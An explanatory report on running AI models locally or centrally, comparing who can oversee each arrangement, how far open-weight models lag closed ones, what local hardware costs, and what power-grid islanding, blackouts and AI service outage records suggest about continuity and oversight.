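# Running capable AI models locally: continuity of service and loss of oversight

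## What it means to run a model centrally or locally

A trained AI language model is a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Current models have from a few billion to a few trillion of them. Training sets the weights, and running the trained model is called inference. During inference, a computer loads the weights into memory, takes in the user's text and calculates a next token (a word or a piece of one), then adds that token to the text and calculates another. An answer of a few hundred words takes several hundred of these rounds. Hosting a model means keeping a computer running with the weights loaded, so that it can answer requests whenever they arrive.

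When a model runs centrally, its weights are stored on a provider's servers and users reach it over a network. Most people use AI this way. When a model runs locally, its weights are stored on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, such as a laptop, a workstation or a rack of servers in a hospital. A local copy keeps working when the provider has an outage or closes the user's account. However, it is usually weaker than a centrally hosted model, and the provider cannot see or stop what anyone does with it.

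### Weights and hardware are separate questions

Who holds a model's weights is a separate matter from whose hardware runs it, though people often confuse "open" with "local". A developer can keep the weights secret (closed weights) or publish them so that anyone can download and run them (open weights). Publishing the weights discloses less than the phrase "open source" suggests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its training data, so someone who downloads such a model can run and alter it but could not rebuild it.

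Together, the two questions give four cases. Anthropic's Claude models have closed weights and run at the provider. Users send text to Anthropic's service and never receive the weights. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has open weights, and many people use it through a commercial host, a company that runs other developers' models and sells access. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, lists a version it reached through one such host, Fireworks. Open weights can also run on the user's own machine. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) describes a Mac Studio desktop on which a model from Alibaba summarises news feeds and files scanned documents. Closed weights on a customer's premises are rarer, but Google has sold its Gemini models this way since 2025, on servers in the customer's data centre.

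Commercial hosts run open models on a large scale. Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). Growth in the use of open models therefore doesn't mean that AI is moving onto people's own computers, because much of that traffic still runs in data centres.

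### Who can oversee what

In the rest of this report, oversight means the ability of someone other than the user to see how people use a model and how it behaves, to restrict it, and to correct or withdraw it. Oversight covers monitoring, misuse prevention and incident response. Monitoring means observing how the model is used and how it behaves. Misuse prevention means blocking harmful requests and the people who make them. Incident response means finding the cause after something has gone wrong, then repairing the model or taking it out of use.

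| | Monitoring | Misuse prevention | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed weights at the provider | Provider | Provider | Provider, for all users at once |
| Open weights at a commercial host | Host | Host; the developer only through training before release | Host, on its own servers only |
| Open weights on the user's machine | Owner of the machine | Owner; the developer only through training, which the owner can undo | Owner |
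| Closed weights on a customer's premises | Customer; provider as far as the contract and hardware allow | Customer and provider | Provider supplies the repair, customer installs it |

A central provider holds all the controls. It can use them to monitor usage, enforce safety limits and set prices that shape how people use the technology, according to *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025). But it may not use them fully. For example, business customers often buy terms under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. The provider can still screen each request as it arrives, but it has little to review afterwards.

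A commercial host has nearly the same technical powers over its own servers. But its refusals affect only its own customers, and a user it bans can use the same weights through a competitor or download them. Still, Sokhansanj points out that running open models in a data centre generally requires large investment and a physical presence, both of which make oversight easier.

On a local machine, all three jobs pass to whoever owns it. If the owner is also the only user, there is no oversight in the sense above. If the owner is a hospital, its IT department can oversee staff by logging what they ask, blocking some of it and removing the model, but no one oversees the hospital itself. To oversee the hospital, an outsider would need its cooperation or, as Sokhansanj observes of local systems in general, would have to hack in. Sokhansanj concedes that evidence on the misuse of local models is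 thin because such misuse is hard to trace, and extrapolates from studies of AI in general.

### How far behind the open models are

The capability a user gives up by leaving the provider is usually measured as a lag in time. The lag runs from the day a closed model first reached a given score on some test to the day an open model matched it.

Epoch does this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single number. In May 2026, Epoch reported that since January the best open-weight models of any size had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the lag had grown slightly since October 2025, when Epoch estimated it at around three months.

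*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures and uses a different index, which the firm Artificial Analysis built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model.

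The lag also depends on the subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports six to seven months for computer security.

Cloutier and colleagues think the gap between open and closed models is closing, in one sense. They divide the history of language models into eras and find that open models take half as long in each new era to match the closed model that began it, most recently about five to six months. But closed developers keep improving their models in the meantime, so open models can catch up with an old leader faster without getting closer to the current one. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows how much the answer depends on the choice of test. His trend line on a single headline index had the gap closing on 3 December 2026, but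 the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was flat, at just under five months. When 3 December came, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

All of this concerns open models of any size, and most of the leading ones will not run on hardware a private person owns. Epoch AI's figure for models that will is from August 2025, when it found that models small enough for one NVIDIA RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card that then cost under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Epoch's 2026 data allow a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 that can fit on such a card after compression, scored about 145 on the Capabilities Index, a score OpenAI's o3 had already passed in April 2025. That makes the lag at least ten months, though the score has a wide margin of error.

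### Months or years

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, claimed in July 2026 that the gap between data-centre and personal hardware is a matter of years. This mostly doesn't contradict Epoch, which describes a lag in benchmark performance rather than the hardware gap.

Size accounts for a good part of the difference. The memory that a model's weights need is easy to work out:

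memory in gigabytes ≈ parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers usually publish weights at 8 or 16 bits each. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, commonly about four, which somewhat reduces quality. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, so even at four bits it needs 1,100 × 4 ÷ 8 = 550 GB of memory. An RTX 5090 graphics card has 32 GB, and the largest desktop Mac has 512 GB (Popular AI, 2026, *M6 Mac mini vs M5 Pro vs M5 Max vs M5 Ultra*). In Mozilla's September figures, the best open model trailed the closed leader by three index points, the best model that fits on one server trailed it by ten, and the best that fits on one graphics card trailed it by 23. Most of the loss in capability therefore comes from the hardware, and little comes from the weights being open.

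In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) predicts that one RTX 5090 will match GLM-5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 itself took six months to overtake the closed GPT-5.2. Together, these figures suggest that even on an enthusiast's forecast, a capability takes about two years to move from a provider's data centre to a single graphics card.

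Benchmark scores probably also overstate small models' abilities. Epoch warned in 2025 that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. Cloutier and colleagues had the same experience with a large model. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on their own tests, but they kept using Fable for their daily work.

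The lag figures don't account for speed. To produce each token, a computer must read the weights it is using from memory, so the rate cannot exceed memory bandwidth divided by the size of those weights. For a 70-billion-parameter model at four bits, the computer must read about 40 GB per token. On a laptop with a memory bandwidth of 546 GB a second, the limit is under 14 tokens a second, and *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports 8 to 12 in practice. Many newer models raise this limit with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the weights for each token, but the computer still needs enough memory to hold all of them.

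Ten or twenty tokens a second is fast enough for a person reading the answer but slow for an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself and produces far more text than anyone reads. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests of small desktop machines. The fastest for a single user cost about $4,000 and produced 19.8 tokens a second, a rate at which a million tokens take 14 hours. With eight requests at once, the best machine produced 40 tokens a second in total, or five for each request, whereas a data centre can add machines to handle more requests.

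Long tasks also use more memory, because the computer stores working data for every token it has processed. For Qwen3.8 27B, Popular AI calculates that this data takes up about 1 GB at 16,000 tokens and 16 GB at the model's limit of 262,000, in addition to the memory needed for the weights.

So the lag in months is a fair guide for short, self-contained requests, while a lag closer to Brundage's figure in years seems right for long agent work. The latter is a judgement, since none of these lag studies compares how much work a personal machine and a data centre get done in a day.

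### What a 128 GB laptop can run, and its price

A MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory is about the most capable laptop for running models locally. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open model that such a machine could run at five tokens a second or more. The best model scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026, with the same memory limit. The article calls this 4.7 times the intelligence, which is more than an index of test scores can support. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, took up 81 GB after heavy quantization. Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 and needed only 15 GB.

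Both scores are for the full-precision versions. According to the article, four-bit copies usually score one to three points lower, and DeepSeek's drops somewhat more. Generation slows by 30 to 50 percent once a conversation passes about 10,000 tokens.

Newer models come closer to the memory limit. RigBase's *Best home rig for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next* lists a 180-billion-parameter model that ran at a fast 68.8 tokens a second on a 128 GB machine. Its weights take about 110 GB at four bits, leaving about 18 GB for the conversation, the operating system and everything else.

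Memory has also become expensive. In June 2026 Apple raised the price of its cheapest MacBook Pro by $400 to $1,999, according to Tyson (2026), in *RAM crisis bites Apple as unprecedented Mac and iPad price rises arrive*. *Apple's rare price hikes signal AI memory boom is reshaping consumer electronics* (Chen, 2026) traced the rises to an AI-driven surge in memory and storage costs. By October a fully upgraded MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory cost $14,549 before tax, according to Adorno (2026), in *How Much Would It Cost To Max Out The New OLED MacBook*. That price overstates the cost of entry because it includes 16 terabytes of storage, far more than a local model needs.

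Memory prices may be slow to fall. *Apple Hardware Price Hikes* (Tsai, 2026) includes a report that the memory maker Micron has signed 16 supply agreements with a minimum price, most of them running to 2030. Demand from AI data centres is thus raising the cost of running models locally, the main alternative to using those centres.

### The decision

Few people have to choose between central and local models for all their work. The Mac Studio owner at TerminalBytes used the local model for news digests and filing, where mistakes do little harm, speed hardly matters and outsiders have little reason to monitor the work. A coding agent that runs for hours needs more capability than the desktop can provide. A request that touches on dangerous biology might too, and in that case the provider's ability to see the traffic protects people other than the user.

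A lot of work isn't clearly suited to either a central or a local model. A hospital may want to keep producing discharge summaries during an outage, keep patient records in the building, and have somebody outside the ward who would notice if the model began to get doses wrong. Running the model on its own machine would meet only the first two needs. For each kind of work, whoever decides has to choose both where the model runs and who, besides the person using it, can see what it does and stop it.

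## What power grids show about decentralization and islanding

A hospital that wants its AI model to keep working through a provider's outage has already solved a similar problem with electricity. It buys power from the public grid and keeps a diesel generator for when the grid fails. Power engineers have studied such arrangements for decades. They have also studied how a grid operator can see and control equipment it doesn't own, a question that matters as much for AI. Their evidence includes simulations, maintenance records and several large blackouts.

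### How a microgrid leaves the grid and returns

A microgrid is a local group of generators and loads (anything that uses power) that can run connected to the main grid or alone. Running alone is called islanding. *Engineering Microgrids Amid the Evolving Electrical Distribution System* (Sharma, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2024) lists a microgrid's parts as generation, storage, loads, an energy management system, a controller and the point of common coupling, where the microgrid joins the main grid.

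Sensors at that point measure the main grid's voltage and frequency. Alternating current runs at 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The frequency falls when users draw more power than generators supply, and rises when they draw less. If the voltage or frequency leaves its permitted range, the controller opens a switch that disconnects the microgrid from the main grid.

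While a local grid is connected to the main grid, the main grid sets the voltage and frequency, and local generators match them. Once the local grid disconnects, a diesel generator or a battery with a grid-forming inverter has to set them. An inverter turns the direct current from a battery or solar panel into alternating current. A grid-forming inverter produces a steady voltage and frequency by itself, whereas most rooftop inverters are grid-following and can only match a voltage and frequency that another source supplies.

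The microgrid must then match generation to load from second to second. A common method is droop control, in which each source lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises:

frequency = frequency at no load − slope × output

A 100 kW battery and a 50 kW generator connected to the same wires must run at the same frequency. If each is set to fall from 50 Hz when idle to 49.5 Hz at full output, a 90 kW load brings the shared frequency to 49.7 Hz. The battery then supplies 60 kW and the generator 30 kW, and they don't need to exchange messages to divide the load this way. If the load exceeds 150 kW, the controller has to disconnect some of it, so the owners need to have decided beforehand which rooms can lose power.

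To reconnect, the controller waits until the main grid is stable, adjusts the local voltage, frequency and phase (the position within each cycle) to match the grid's, then closes the switch. Closing it out of phase can damage generators.

A small islanded grid is harder to keep steady than a large grid. *Microgrids R&D Strategic Plans* (Ollis, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), a draft strategy for the US Department of Energy, attributes this to low inertia, meaning that the island has few heavy spinning machines to slow a change in frequency. Short circuits also draw less current on an island, so protective devices have more difficulty detecting them. The draft allows worse voltage and frequency during serious failures, provided that power keeps flowing. It also notes that switching to a diesel generator still leaves a momentary gap in power, which can force an expensive restart of an MRI scanner.

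How long an island can last depends on its equipment. Each of three fire stations in Fremont, California, has a 40 kW solar canopy and a 95 kWh battery, which would carry a steady 10 kW load for nine and a half hours without sun. The Marine Corps air station at Miramar, with solar, landfill gas, storage, diesel and natural gas, can run hundreds of buildings for up to 21 days. Sharma and colleagues report that Miramar also supplied power to the surrounding region during a heat wave, which reduced rolling blackouts.

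### Why ordinary rooftop solar has to switch off

Most houses with solar panels lose power in a blackout, even at noon. Grid rules require an ordinary rooftop inverter to shut down when the grid fails, a requirement engineers call anti-islanding. In the United States, the standard IEEE 1547 allows two seconds for the shutdown. A street that stayed live by accident could kill a line worker who believed the wires were dead. Nobody would be regulating the street's voltage, and when the utility restored the supply, it could connect two systems that had drifted out of phase.

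Detecting the outage can be difficult. The voltage or frequency usually moves out of range as soon as the grid is gone, but both can stay normal if the panels on a street happen to produce almost exactly what the street is using. Many inverters therefore constantly try to shift the frequency slightly. A large grid holds the frequency steady, but on a small island it drifts until it crosses a limit and the inverter shuts down.

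The rule prohibits only accidental islands. A house with a battery, a grid-forming inverter and a switch that isolates it from the street may keep its lights on. Unsupervised equipment is therefore off by default, and an owner who wants to run it disconnected from the grid must first install the switch, which protects people outside the house.

### Many small generators or a few large ones

Having many small generators makes a grid sturdier against some failures but not others. Rohden, Sorge and colleagues examined this in *Self-Organized Synchronization in Decentralized Power Grids* (2012), using a simplified British transmission grid of 120 nodes and 165 lines. They randomly chose ten nodes as power plants, each producing 11 units of power, and the other 110 nodes were consumers that used one unit each.

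The model treats every node as a rotating machine. In simplified notation, its phase φ obeys

φ″ = P − αφ′ + Σ K sin(φ of neighbour − φ)

where P is the power the machine produces (positive) or consumes (negative), α is friction and K is the capacity of the line to each neighbour. The sum is the power arriving over the lines. A machine that runs ahead of its neighbours sends them power and slows down, and one that lags receives power and speeds up, so strong enough lines pull all the machines into step without any central control.

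With one generator and one consumer, a steady state exists only if the line's capacity, K, is larger than the power it must carry, P. Even then, the pair may also have a blackout state, in which the two machines turn at different speeds. A large enough shock can push the pair from normal operation into a blackout that continues after the shock ends. Rohden and colleagues note that operators often run real grids in the range where both states are possible, because spare line capacity is expensive.

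They then replaced the large plants one at a time, each with ten small generators placed at random, and ran two kinds of test. In one, they removed a single line and checked whether the grid stayed synchronized. As the grid became more decentralized, fewer lines were critical to keeping it synchronized, because power had more routes to its users. Replacing just one plant made two critical lines dispensable, while six others remained critical.

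The other test raised every consumer's demand for five seconds. Here decentralization reduced the largest surge from which the grid could recover, but only moderately. Even fully decentralized grids recovered from surges a few times larger than the normal load.

Rohden and colleagues also found that decentralized grids needed less line capacity to synchronize, but newer work qualifies this. The 2012 model gave every machine the same inertia, whereas a large generator has more than a small one. Kim and Arenas (2026), in *Decentralization can hinder frequency synchronization in power grids through multiple phase transitions*, made inertia and friction grow with the power each node produces and consumes. They simulated 1,024 nodes, each linked to three others, and varied the share of nodes with a generator.

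As that share rose, the line strength needed for the whole grid to synchronize fell at first, then rose again past a middling share. At around 60 to 80 percent, the grid synchronized in two steps, with many of the nodes without generators joining late. With real data on British solar panels and London households, the rise mostly disappeared, but further decentralization also brought hardly any benefit over a broad range. The effect also vanished when Kim and Arenas began with a synchronized grid and gradually weakened its lines. The effect therefore seems to matter more for restarting a grid than for keeping a running one synchronized.

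### How many links to have with the neighbours

A local system also needs a policy on its connections to other systems, which bring help but can also bring trouble. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, studied this balance with a sandpile model, a standard way to simulate cascading failures. Grains of sand, which represent load, drop at random onto the nodes of a network. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it topples and sends one grain along each link, which may topple its neighbours too. In a single network, each toppling causes about one more on average, so most cascades die out quickly but a few become very large.

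Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each. Each node had three links within its own network, and random links joined the two networks. They dropped two million grains of load onto the nodes and counted the cascades that toppled more than half of one network. The chance of such a cascade fell by 70 percent as the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from 0.1 percent to about 7.5 percent, but it increased again when the share rose further.

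A few links between two networks help because excess load drains into the neighbouring network, which usually absorbs it. With many links, the load returns more easily and the neighbour's own cascades spread across. Each added link also raises the total load the two networks can hold, which increases the size of the largest possible cascade. The biggest cascades across both networks therefore grew with every link, even while each network by itself was becoming safer. When Brummitt and colleagues moved existing links instead of adding new ones, this growth largely disappeared, so the extra load had caused most of it.

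Brummitt and colleagues repeated the simulation on the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, with 439 and 504 nodes and eight lines between them. Doubling the lines to 16 made the largest cascades within a grid smaller, so the two grids had fewer links than the best number. When two networks have unequal capacity, the one with less suffers more from its neighbour's cascades and does best with fewer links. The percentages shouldn't be applied to any real grid, because the simulation uses sand, which does not obey the laws of electric current. But the best point remained somewhere between isolation and full connection when the researchers changed the size and layout of the networks.

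Texas shows the danger of having too few links to other grids. Most of the state has its own grid, partly because Texan utilities long kept their power within the state to avoid federal regulation. In February 2021, a severe freeze disabled gas wells, pipelines and power plants as demand for heating soared. The grid operator, ERCOT, had to cut off up to 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a total collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and the state health department later attributed 246 deaths to the storm.

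ERCOT's links to its neighbours could carry only about 1,200 MW, or 6 percent of the demand it had to cut. The grids to the north and east had also lost power plants in the cold, but they imported as much as 13,000 MW from regions farther east and cut far less demand. More lines would have helped Texas but not prevented the crisis, because its nearest neighbours were in the same storm and had little power to spare. When one event disables several supposedly independent systems at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. AI providers have also had overlapping outages.

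Texas's separate grid brought independence from a federal overseer but made electricity service more prone to interruption. Running an AI model locally also brings independence from an overseer, but it makes service less prone to interruption.

### One generator for each building or a shared set

Diesel generators supply about 85 percent of the backup power for critical infrastructure in the United States. Marqusee and Jenket (2020), in *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, found that a single well-maintained generator had only an 80 percent chance of lasting through a two-week outage, though the people who install generators often assume that they always work. The paper draws on two large sets of operating records and separates three things that common reliability figures combine: whether a generator is available when the outage begins, whether it starts and takes up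 the load, and whether it then runs until the grid returns.

The estimate has since come down. Marqusee and Stringer (2023), in *Distributed Energy Resource (DER) Reliability for Backup Electric Power Systems*, recommend these figures for a well-maintained machine: it is available 99.5 percent of the time, fails to start on 0.94 percent of attempts, and runs for an average of 1,100 hours before it breaks down. If the risk of a breakdown is the same in every hour, the chance of getting through an outage of t hours is

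0.995 × 0.9906 × e^(−t/1,100)

For two weeks (336 hours), this gives 73 percent. Almost all of the risk comes from the last factor, so a short monthly test, which mostly shows that the engine starts, is little help in predicting how it would run through a long outage.

Maintenance matters more than any other factor in these records. A survey of 147 poorly maintained generators in Hong Kong found that they ran for an average of 61 hours before failing. With that average and the survey's 1.65 percent rate of failed starts, the same formula gives a generator less than an even chance of starting and running for two days. None of the figures include failures from running out of fuel.

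When each building depends on its own generator, the chance that at least one building loses power grows with the number of buildings. For ten buildings with one well-maintained generator each, the chance that all ten have power throughout the two weeks is 0.73 to the tenth power, or about 4 percent. *Impact of Emergency Diesel Generator Reliability on Microgrids and Building-Tied Systems* (2021) puts the chance of powering every building for two weeks at 20 percent or less with separate generators and at least 93 percent when the buildings share generators through a microgrid. Even two generators per building were too few for an outage of several days.

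Sharing helps because a working generator can take over from a broken one in another building. Suppose each of the ten generators could power two buildings. Any five would then be enough, and by the same formula, the chance that at least five are still running after two weeks without repairs is about 97 percent, assuming they fail independently. A shared system also adds weak points, namely the cables between the buildings and a controller that somebody could hack.

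### How operators control equipment they do not own

Millions of small generators can bring down a grid if they all do the same thing at once, though a few thousand are no concern to its operator. Operators have dealt with this in three main ways: they keep registers of the generators, prescribe their settings, and in some places can turn equipment down remotely.

Grid operators use registration to learn which systems exist and where they are. Since 2019 Germany has required owners to enter every grid-connected generator, including small rooftop systems, in a national register. Australia's register, which opened in 2020, covers rooftop solar and home batteries and records technical details such as inverter settings. Neither register shows what a system is doing at a given moment.

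An inverter's settings determine in advance how it responds to a disturbance, so it can respond without any communication. The settings also have to meet two conflicting requirements. The inverter should switch off quickly after a real outage but stay on during a brief disturbance, because losing many generators then would make the disturbance worse. Early rules mostly covered switching off. IEEE 1547 did not require inverters to stay connected through brief disturbances until its 2018 revision.

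A bad setting proved expensive in Germany. From the mid-2000s, its rules told small solar systems to disconnect at once if the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while there was little solar power, but by 2011 there were many gigawatts of it. On a sunny day, a modest rise in frequency could have switched off far more generation than the 3 GW that continental Europe keeps in reserve for sudden losses, and the frequency would then have plunged.

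These inverters all worked as the rules required, and the danger came from so many of them having the same instruction. A July 2012 ordinance required about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kW to be retrofitted in stages up to the end of 2014. Network operators knew whom to contact because they were already paying the owners for their electricity. Estimates of the cost ranged from €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €560 per system, and electricity customers paid it through their bills. New inverters now reduce their output gradually as the frequency rises above 50.2 Hz.

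Britain has had to do something similar. New Power's *Wild fire caused European 'grid split' event in July* mentions a long-running British programme to get generator owners to change their settings so that the generators stay on during disturbances.

In Australia, operators can also intervene directly. Rooftop solar has at times met all of South Australia's demand, which leaves the operator little room to run the large machines that keep the grid stable. Since September 2020, every new solar system in the state has needed an agent, a registered company that can disconnect it remotely on instruction. The state first used this authority in March 2021. In November 2022, a storm cut the state's main link to the rest of the country, and its grid ran as an island for a week. The operator had rooftop systems turned down on several of those days to keep the grid stable.

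In October 2024, Victoria extended a similar requirement, called an emergency backstop, to new and replacement household systems. In both states, older systems are exempt until their owners replace them. The control signal generally travels over the owner's internet connection, which can fail. On South Australia's flexible connections, an inverter that loses contact with the network company falls back to a low fixed export limit of 1.5 kW, so the owner gains nothing by unplugging the internet cable.

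### What operators could not see in Spain

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first of its kind.

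Excessive voltage caused the blackout. Generators and other equipment can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. As the voltage climbed, some generators disconnected to protect themselves. They then stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation within about 78 seconds. Automatic load shedding worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had planned for a shortage of generation and falling frequency, not for rising voltage.

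Rooftop solar contributed to the voltage rise before the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. Grid operators largely could not see systems under 1 MW and could not control them. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that many of these systems switched off as the voltage on the transmission grid rose, so the houses drew power from the grid instead. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the slides from its press briefing, more power then flowed down to the local networks. As a result, some transmission lines carried less power, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage.

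The figures Power Magazine reports suggest that small hidden generators played a smaller role than the "massive" one it describes. Net demand on the local networks rose by about 317 MW, and the panel attributed only part of that to rooftop systems. Another 208 MW of distributed wind and solar shut down or cut its output for unknown reasons. Three groups of larger plants lost a total of about 2,010 MW. Several large conventional generators also gave less voltage support than the rules required, and many large renewable plants ran in a mode that did not respond to voltage. Staff had to connect important voltage-control equipment by hand, which took too long.

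Poor visibility probably did more harm afterwards. During the restoration, operators built small islands of working grid and tried to join them. Solar generation that they could neither see nor control made some of these islands unstable, and several attempts to restart regions from within failed. Telephone links to local network companies and generators also failed. Investigators had to negotiate for data, and the panel recommends a permanent framework for sharing it. Its other proposals include small solar systems that can stay connected during high voltage, clear rules for reconnecting them, and realistic tests of restarting and island operation every three years.

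Spain and Portugal had an earlier warning in July 2021, when a fault separated them from the rest of the European grid for about an hour and an estimated 3.8 GW of small and medium generation disconnected itself, as New Power reports. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) concluded that preventing such losses was essential to security. Solar installations under 1 MW were still disconnecting four years later.

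### Where the comparison with AI fails

Unlike electricity, AI models can be copied. Anyone with an open-weight model can duplicate it in minutes, and a register of machines would not show how many copies exist. A solar system has to be bought, installed and wired to the grid, which gives an inspector or a network company a chance to set terms. Copying also makes AI easier to back up than power, because a spare copy costs little until somebody buys hardware to run it. An overloaded AI server makes its users wait rather than cutting them all off, as an overloaded island does. Spare copies also don't have to synchronize with anything, so the work on synchronization by Rohden and colleagues and by Kim and Arenas has no direct counterpart in AI.

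A generator's size limits the harm its owner can do by misusing it. The owner of a 10 kW solar system can endanger a line worker or annoy the neighbours, but it takes a great many such systems acting together to threaten a grid. Grid rules can therefore work even if some owners ignore them. The harm that one copy of an AI model can do does not depend in the same way on the size of the machine running it. If a model can give real help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, even one uncontrolled copy may be too many, so a rule that 95 percent of owners follow could still fail.

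Disconnection limits a local model less than it limits a rooftop solar inverter. An ordinary inverter produces no power without the grid, and its owner also wants the connection to buy electricity at night and sell it by day, so the grid operator can set conditions for connecting. A local model without internet access loses web search and other online tools, but it reasons, writes and codes as well as before. Anyone who has downloaded open weights needs nothing more from the developer. A model will stop when it loses contact only if someone builds that in before handing it over, for example with a time-limited licence, and prevents the owner from removing it.

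| Lesson from power grids | Counterpart in AI | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of a microgrid choose in advance which loads to keep | Choose which tasks move to a weaker local model in an outage | Fully |
| Shared generators outlast one per building | Departments share several local servers instead of relying on one machine each | Well for hardware faults; identical models still share the same errors |
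| Backup needs long tests under load | Staff do real work on the fallback for days at a time | Well, though software does not wear out like an engine |
| A moderate number of links to neighbours works best | Keep access to a second provider as well as a local model | Partly; the same event can hit both providers |
| One setting in 315,000 systems became a danger | One flaw is present in every copy of a popular model | Fully, and a recall is harder because nobody has a list of the copies |
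| Network companies set terms at connection | A provider sets terms for closed weights on a customer's premises | Only where the customer still needs the provider; hardly at all for open weights |
| Equipment that loses contact falls back to a safe limit | A local model stops or does less when it loses contact | Only if the developer builds it in and the owner cannot remove it |
| Inverter makers had data that grid operators lacked | Records of what a local model did before an incident | Poorly; the developer of a downloaded model receives no data unless the owner sends it |

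## How much continuity a local model adds

A local model is useful as a backup only while the central one is unavailable. The continuity it adds therefore depends on how often, for how long and why the central service fails, and on whether the local copy works at those times.

### Five ways to lose a central model

A provider can break its own service. OpenAI traced an outage on 25 July 2026 to a configuration update that was incompatible with an internal service already in use. Logins and other requests failed across ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API that other companies' software uses to call OpenAI's models. Engineers reversed the update, but a bug in the system that deploys such changes had gone unnoticed, and errors returned.

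Providers also rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and a study by the network-testing company Ookla found that cloud failures can spread to the AI services that depend on the cloud. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services led US users to file more than 315,000 problem reports, and a fault in Microsoft's Azure nine days later produced nearly 96,000. Both figures come from IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of the study.

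Users can lose their network connection while the provider is working normally, for example when a builder cuts an office's cable or a government shuts down a country's internet. Iran's shutdown began on 28 February 2026, and traffic was still only 40 percent of its earlier level on 27 May, according to Cloudflare's *Natural disasters and government interference*. Cloudflare also recorded a shutdown in Iran in January and one in Uganda that fully ended on 26 January.

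A government can order a provider to cut users off, as the United States did in June 2026. A provider can also withdraw a model for its own reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, then restored it for paying users after complaints.

A second provider and a local copy protect against different things:

| Cause | Second central provider | Local copy |
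|---|---|---|
| Provider fault | Usually helps | Helps |
| Shared cloud fault | Helps only if it uses other data centres | Helps |
| Lost network | No help | Helps, but without web search or other online tools |
| Legal cut-off | Helps only if the order does not reach it | Helps if the owner already has the weights and may lawfully use them |
| Withdrawal of a model | Offers a different model | Keeps an open-weight model unchanged; cannot replace a closed one exactly |

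### How often central services fail

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) covers every outage and incident that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published on their status pages up to August 2024. ChatGPT had 70 outages in 19 months, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude had 30 in 14 months. The median incident took 1.32 hours to resolve for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude. The mean times were more than three hours because a few incidents lasted much longer. About 6 percent of OpenAI's incidents and 8 percent of Anthropic's lasted over a day.

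Availability, the share of time a service works, averaged 99.66 percent for ChatGPT, 99.84 percent for Claude and 99.59 percent for Character.AI over the whole period. These figures understate the trouble users had, because Chu and colleagues applied OpenAI's discount to all three companies, counting each minute of partial outage, which affects only some users, as 0.3 minutes. Of Claude's 30 outages, 28 were partial. If every minute counted in full, its 3,017 minutes of outage in 418 days would lower its availability to about 99.5 percent.

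OpenAI and Anthropic also had more incidents on weekdays than at weekends, and incidents at all three companies peaked between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. An American office therefore loses a larger share of its working time than the yearly average, and a night shift loses a smaller share.

Users rarely know how long an outage will last. On 10 April 2024, OpenAI began investigating a ChatGPT failure at 17:56, nearly half an hour after user reports began to rise. Its engineers identified the fault at 20:39 and installed a fix ten minutes later. A user deciding at 18:30 whether to switch to a backup had no information about how long the outage would last. Only about 6 percent of the incident reports included a later explanation of the cause.

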